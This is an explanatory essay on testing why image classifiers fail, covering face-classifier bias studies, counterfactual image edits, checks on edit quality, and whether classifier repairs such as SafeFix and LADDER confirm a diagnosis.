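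Skin tone probably had a small effect on these classifiers, but it can't account for most of the gap. Both papers conclude that skin tone by itself has a minimal effect, which is slightly too strong. The 2019 classifier was 78% accurate on darker-skinned women, or about 39 errors, and lightening corrected up to a quarter of them. Neither paper reports how many right answers lightening turned wrong, so readers can't run McNemar's test. In three of the four experiments on darker-skinned women, lightening also moved the average score slightly towards "female", by more than chance would explain.

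Muthukumar and colleagues then considered hair length. Of the 33 darker-skinned women IBM's classifier misclassified, 29 had short hair. If hair length made no difference, about 24 would have had short hair, because 72% of all the darker-skinned women did. By the paper's figures, the classifier correctly classified 75% of the darker-skinned women with short hair and 92% of those with long hair.

Muthukumar and colleagues had no convincing way to edit hair, so they trained new classifiers on photographs cropped to the face. These also did worse on darker-skinned women. One version scored 66% on them and 81% on lighter-skinned women. They concluded that hair length wasn't the cause either, and suggested that differences in lips, eyes and cheeks, including makeup, might be.

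In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) generated faces so that they could change the hair. Their image generator, StyleGAN2, turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. The researchers had people rate 5,000 random faces, then used the ratings to work out how to adjust the numbers to change one attribute. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine, so the researchers corrected each adjustment so that it didn't change the other rated attributes.

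They then generated 1,000 sets of eight matched faces, covering every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Five people rated every image on each of eight scales, including how fake it looked. The researchers used these ratings to determine the correct answer, because a generated face has no real gender and the generator sometimes failed to produce the intended attributes. They removed unrealistic and ambiguous images and those of children and teenagers, which left 5,335 of the 8,000 images.

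The researchers tested two of their own classifiers, which had both done much worse on darker-skinned women in the parliament photographs. On the generated faces, the classifiers made more errors on women with short hair than on those with long hair. Age and facial hair also affected the error rate. Skin tone had no consistent effect among faces of the same gender and hair length. In the parliament photographs, skin tone and hair length were closely linked, so the effect of short hair looked like an effect of dark skin.

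### Why the studies disagree about hair

Muthukumar and colleagues removed hair from the photographs and trained new classifiers, while Balakrishnan and colleagues changed the hair and kept the classifiers fixed. A classifier trained without hair has to rely on other features, so its errors show that a gap can arise without hair, but not that IBM's original classifier ignored hair. The two results are compatible, since a classifier trained with hair can use it as a cue for gender even if one trained without it can still do worse on darker-skinned women because of facial features. Ruling out hair length would have required editing it in the photographs and testing the original classifier on them.

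The finding on skin tone has weaknesses too. When the generator turned darker-skinned men into women, it tended to add earrings, which nobody had rated. The earrings may have helped the classifiers recognise darker-skinned women and so hidden an effect of skin tone. The researchers also dropped faces whose gender the raters found ambiguous, where a small effect would be easiest to see. Still, the test with generated faces and the test that changed the brightness of real photographs have different flaws, and both suggest that skin tone has a small effect at most.

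Darker-skinned women in *Gender Shades* still received wrong answers far more often, whatever the reason. Balakrishnan and colleagues distinguish disparate treatment, where changing the attribute alone changes the outcome, from disparate impact, where one group gets worse outcomes in practice. Their experiment is evidence against disparate treatment by skin tone, but it doesn't affect the evidence for disparate impact.

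The right fix depends on what causes the errors. The parliament results suggest adding photographs of darker-skinned women to the training data. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, along with more children, teenagers and possibly older people.

*Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) studies a related task, identifying people, and attributes systems' lower accuracy on women to hairstyle, makeup and face shape. It also names hairstyle as one of the main problems in gender classification. All of these studies concern systems from 2021 or earlier.

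### How edits fail

An edit can change more than intended, as with the earrings. Balakrishnan and colleagues also found that lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard, which may be why longer hair didn't raise the error rate for men. An edit can also leave artefacts, such as unnatural textures, that confuse a classifier by themselves. And it can change the correct answer, so that a right answer counts as an error.

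*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) automated this kind of experiment and ran into all of these problems. It captions a photograph, then has a language model change one part of the caption, such as the background or an adjective. An image generator edits the photograph to match. In one example, a classifier recognised a dog sled pulled by huskies but not the same sled pulled by schnauzers.

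As a control, the researchers passed photographs through the generator without changing the caption. The table shows the accuracy of four classifiers on 15 ImageNet categories.

| Classifier | Original | Reconstructed without an edit | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 48.3% |

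The generator alone did almost no harm. However, the edited images were much further from the originals than the reconstructed ones (55.4 against 13.6 on FID, a common measure of the difference between two sets of images). The control therefore can't exclude artefacts that appear only when the generator makes a real change. A better control would change something irrelevant by a similar amount. The comparison with random word changes comes close. Those edits lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only one point but CLIP's by six, most of its eight-point drop.

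Fifteen people checked 50 of the edited images and found that the original label still fitted 95% of them. The other 5% could still account for most of the 5.8-point drop in ResNet-50's measured accuracy. If the model got 80% of those images right before the edit and none afterwards, its accuracy would fall by four points. One edit made the label wrong by replacing a typewriter with a stapler in a photograph labelled "space bar". Other edits changed people in unintended ways. Turning a woman into a lifeguard also changed her apparent gender, and turning people into athletes changed their apparent race.

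Darkening and blurring need no image generator, so they are less likely to add unrelated objects such as earrings or staplers. But strong blur can make a sign impossible to read, so the developers should ask people to read a sample of the blurred signs. If people can't read them either, the classifier is failing because the picture no longer contains the answer, and extra training won't help much.

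### Checking every edit

In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) edit images to test whether vision-language models explain their answers correctly, and they check each edit before using it. In one example, a model answered that a photograph showed rugby because the ball was oval. The researchers used an image editor to replace the ball with a round one and asked the model again. It still answered "rugby" and still described the ball as oval.

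A program outlines the object to be edited, with a small margin, and aligns the old and new images. It then counts the pixels that have changed noticeably in colour or structure. An edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline have changed and fewer than 30% of those outside it. The researchers retry each failed edit once. About a fifth pass on the second try, and the researchers exclude the rest.

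The 30% limit is loose. If the object fills 5% of the picture, an edit can pass even when the changes outside the object cover more than a quarter of the whole picture. Still, the program's verdicts on 128 edits matched two human checkers' verdicts 90% and 95% of the time, while the checkers agreed with each other 87% of the time. Because failed edits are excluded, the results describe only the attributes that the editor can change cleanly.

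This check suits objects but not darkness or blur, which alter the whole picture. For the road signs, the developers could measure brightness and sharpness before and after each edit and confirm that the darkened copies are as sharp as the originals.

Ding and colleagues don't expect every edit to change the answer. A model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen can still recognise it without the headlights, but its new explanation shouldn't mention them. The same redundancy affects tests of error hypotheses. If glare and rain are each enough to make the classifier fail, removing the glare from a rainy photograph won't correct the error, even though glare does cause errors in dry weather. The developers would have to remove each one separately and then both together.

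The best model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave a consistent answer and explanation in about 60% of the tests. The figure fell to 54% when the researchers used a different language model to select the features and judge the responses. A model's own account of why it gave a wrong answer is therefore only a hypothesis to test. Ding and colleagues add that passing their test means only that these edits revealed no inconsistency, not that the explanation is true.

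### Whether a successful repair confirms the cause

If a shortage of dark training photographs causes errors, adding more of them should reduce the errors. A reduction wouldn't prove that the shortage was the cause, though, because extra data can help for other reasons.

In *SafeFix*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for rare attributes for which a classifier's accuracy is below average. They edit training photographs to show those attributes, use a vision-language model to discard failed edits, and retrain the classifier on the enlarged dataset. In one experiment, the classifier decided whether celebrities were wearing lipstick. Adding 1,000 edited photographs with red hair, brown skin and sad expressions raised overall accuracy from 90.7% to 91.7%.

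The evidence that this repaired a specific weakness is thin. After the researchers added 10,000 edited photographs, the number of red-haired people classified correctly rose from 559 to 567 out of 621, a gain of 1.3 points, while accuracy on the whole validation set rose by about one point. The gain of eight is also a net figure, and the paper doesn't report how many answers changed in each direction. McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.008 if eight answers had turned right and none wrong, but about 0.33 if 30 had turned right and 22 wrong.

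Xu and colleagues also used the same validation photographs to find the weak slices and measure the repair. A slice that looks weak partly by luck tends to improve after any retraining. They count a rare slice as weak if its accuracy is at least one point below average, but a slice of 621 photographs will fall that far below average by chance about one time in five. They report two starting accuracies for red hair, 89.0% and 90.0%, and only the lower one counts as weak under this rule.

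One of their experiments includes a partial control. For another classifier, yellow hair and red hair were both rare, but only yellow hair had low accuracy. Adding yellow-haired photographs raised accuracy on yellow hair by 5.1 points, while adding red-haired ones lowered accuracy on red hair by 0.8 points, so rarity alone doesn't explain the improvement. But a slice chosen for its low accuracy has more room to improve, and its measured accuracy is more likely to have been low by chance. Adding red-haired photographs also improved accuracy overall and on sad expressions about as much as adding yellow-haired ones did, which suggests that part of the benefit came from adding edited photographs of any kind.

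*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) repairs a classifier without adding new kinds of images. It finds sentences in captions or medical reports that fit the classifier's correct answers better than its errors. GPT-4o uses these sentences to propose attributes that the classifier may depend on. For chest X-rays of collapsed lungs, it proposed chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat the condition. According to LADDER's labels, the classifier recognised about 98% of the collapsed lungs with tubes and 31% of those without.

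Those labels may well depend on the classifier's errors, because LADDER computes them from the classifier's internal representation of each image. If they do, they exaggerate the gap. In the paper's main comparison of repair methods, the original classifier is 60% accurate on collapsed lungs without tubes.

For each proposed attribute, LADDER retrains only the classifier's last layer, on held-out images balanced between those with and without the attribute. To classify a new image, it uses the last layer retrained for the attribute that best fits the image. The table shows accuracy on the group where the classifier did worst. Waterbirds is a dataset in which water birds usually appear in front of water and land birds in front of land.

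| Method | Collapsed lungs | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 60.3% | 69.1% |
| JTT | 70.4% | 84.5% |
| DFR | 70.5% | 88.2% |
| LADDER | 76.2% | 91.4% |

JTT, a method from 2021, gives extra weight to training examples that a first version of the classifier got wrong. It doesn't name an attribute, yet it achieved roughly two thirds of LADDER's improvement on both datasets, so much of the gain is possible without a correct diagnosis. Like LADDER, DFR retrains the last layer on balanced data, but it uses known group labels, so LADDER's advantage over it can't come simply from better knowledge of the true attribute.

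The improvement also doesn't show whether the errors came from chest tubes or from something that accompanies them. LADDER proposed fluid levels and trapped pockets of air as well, and patients with tubes may have larger or more obvious collapses. Balancing the images by tubes partly balances these other features too. Editing the tubes out of X-rays and testing the original classifier on the results would give more direct evidence, provided the edits left the lung unchanged.

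A failed repair doesn't rule out an attribute as the cause of the errors. Blur, for example, may cause errors by destroying the detail needed to read a sign, in which case training on thousands of blurred photographs might not help. The repair may also have used too few examples, or edited photographs that don't resemble photographs with real blur.

### A control group for repairs

To test a diagnosis with a repair, the developers need to compare that repair with an equally large one aimed at something else. They could train three versions of the road-sign classifier, each with 500 extra photographs showing the same mix of signs, and measure how much each version reduces errors on new night photographs.

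| Extra training photographs | Expected result if too few blurred examples cause the night errors | Expected result if too few dark examples cause them |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp day (control) | Small reduction | Small reduction |
| Sharp night | About the same as the control | Larger reduction |
| Blurred day | Larger reduction | About the same as the control |

The control measures how much 500 additional photographs help regardless of darkness or blur. The evidence for each diagnosis is how much the version testing it outperforms the control. Because training involves randomness, such as in the classifier's starting values, the developers should train each version several times and compare the averages.

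For SafeFix, a suitable control would be to edit the same original photographs to show an unrelated attribute, apply the same filter, and add the same number of images to the training data. For LADDER, the analyst could shuffle the attribute labels before balancing the images, keeping the number of examples and the mix of correct answers the same. If the shuffled labels improved the model nearly as much, the improvement would be due to the retraining, and the diagnosis would still need to be tested.
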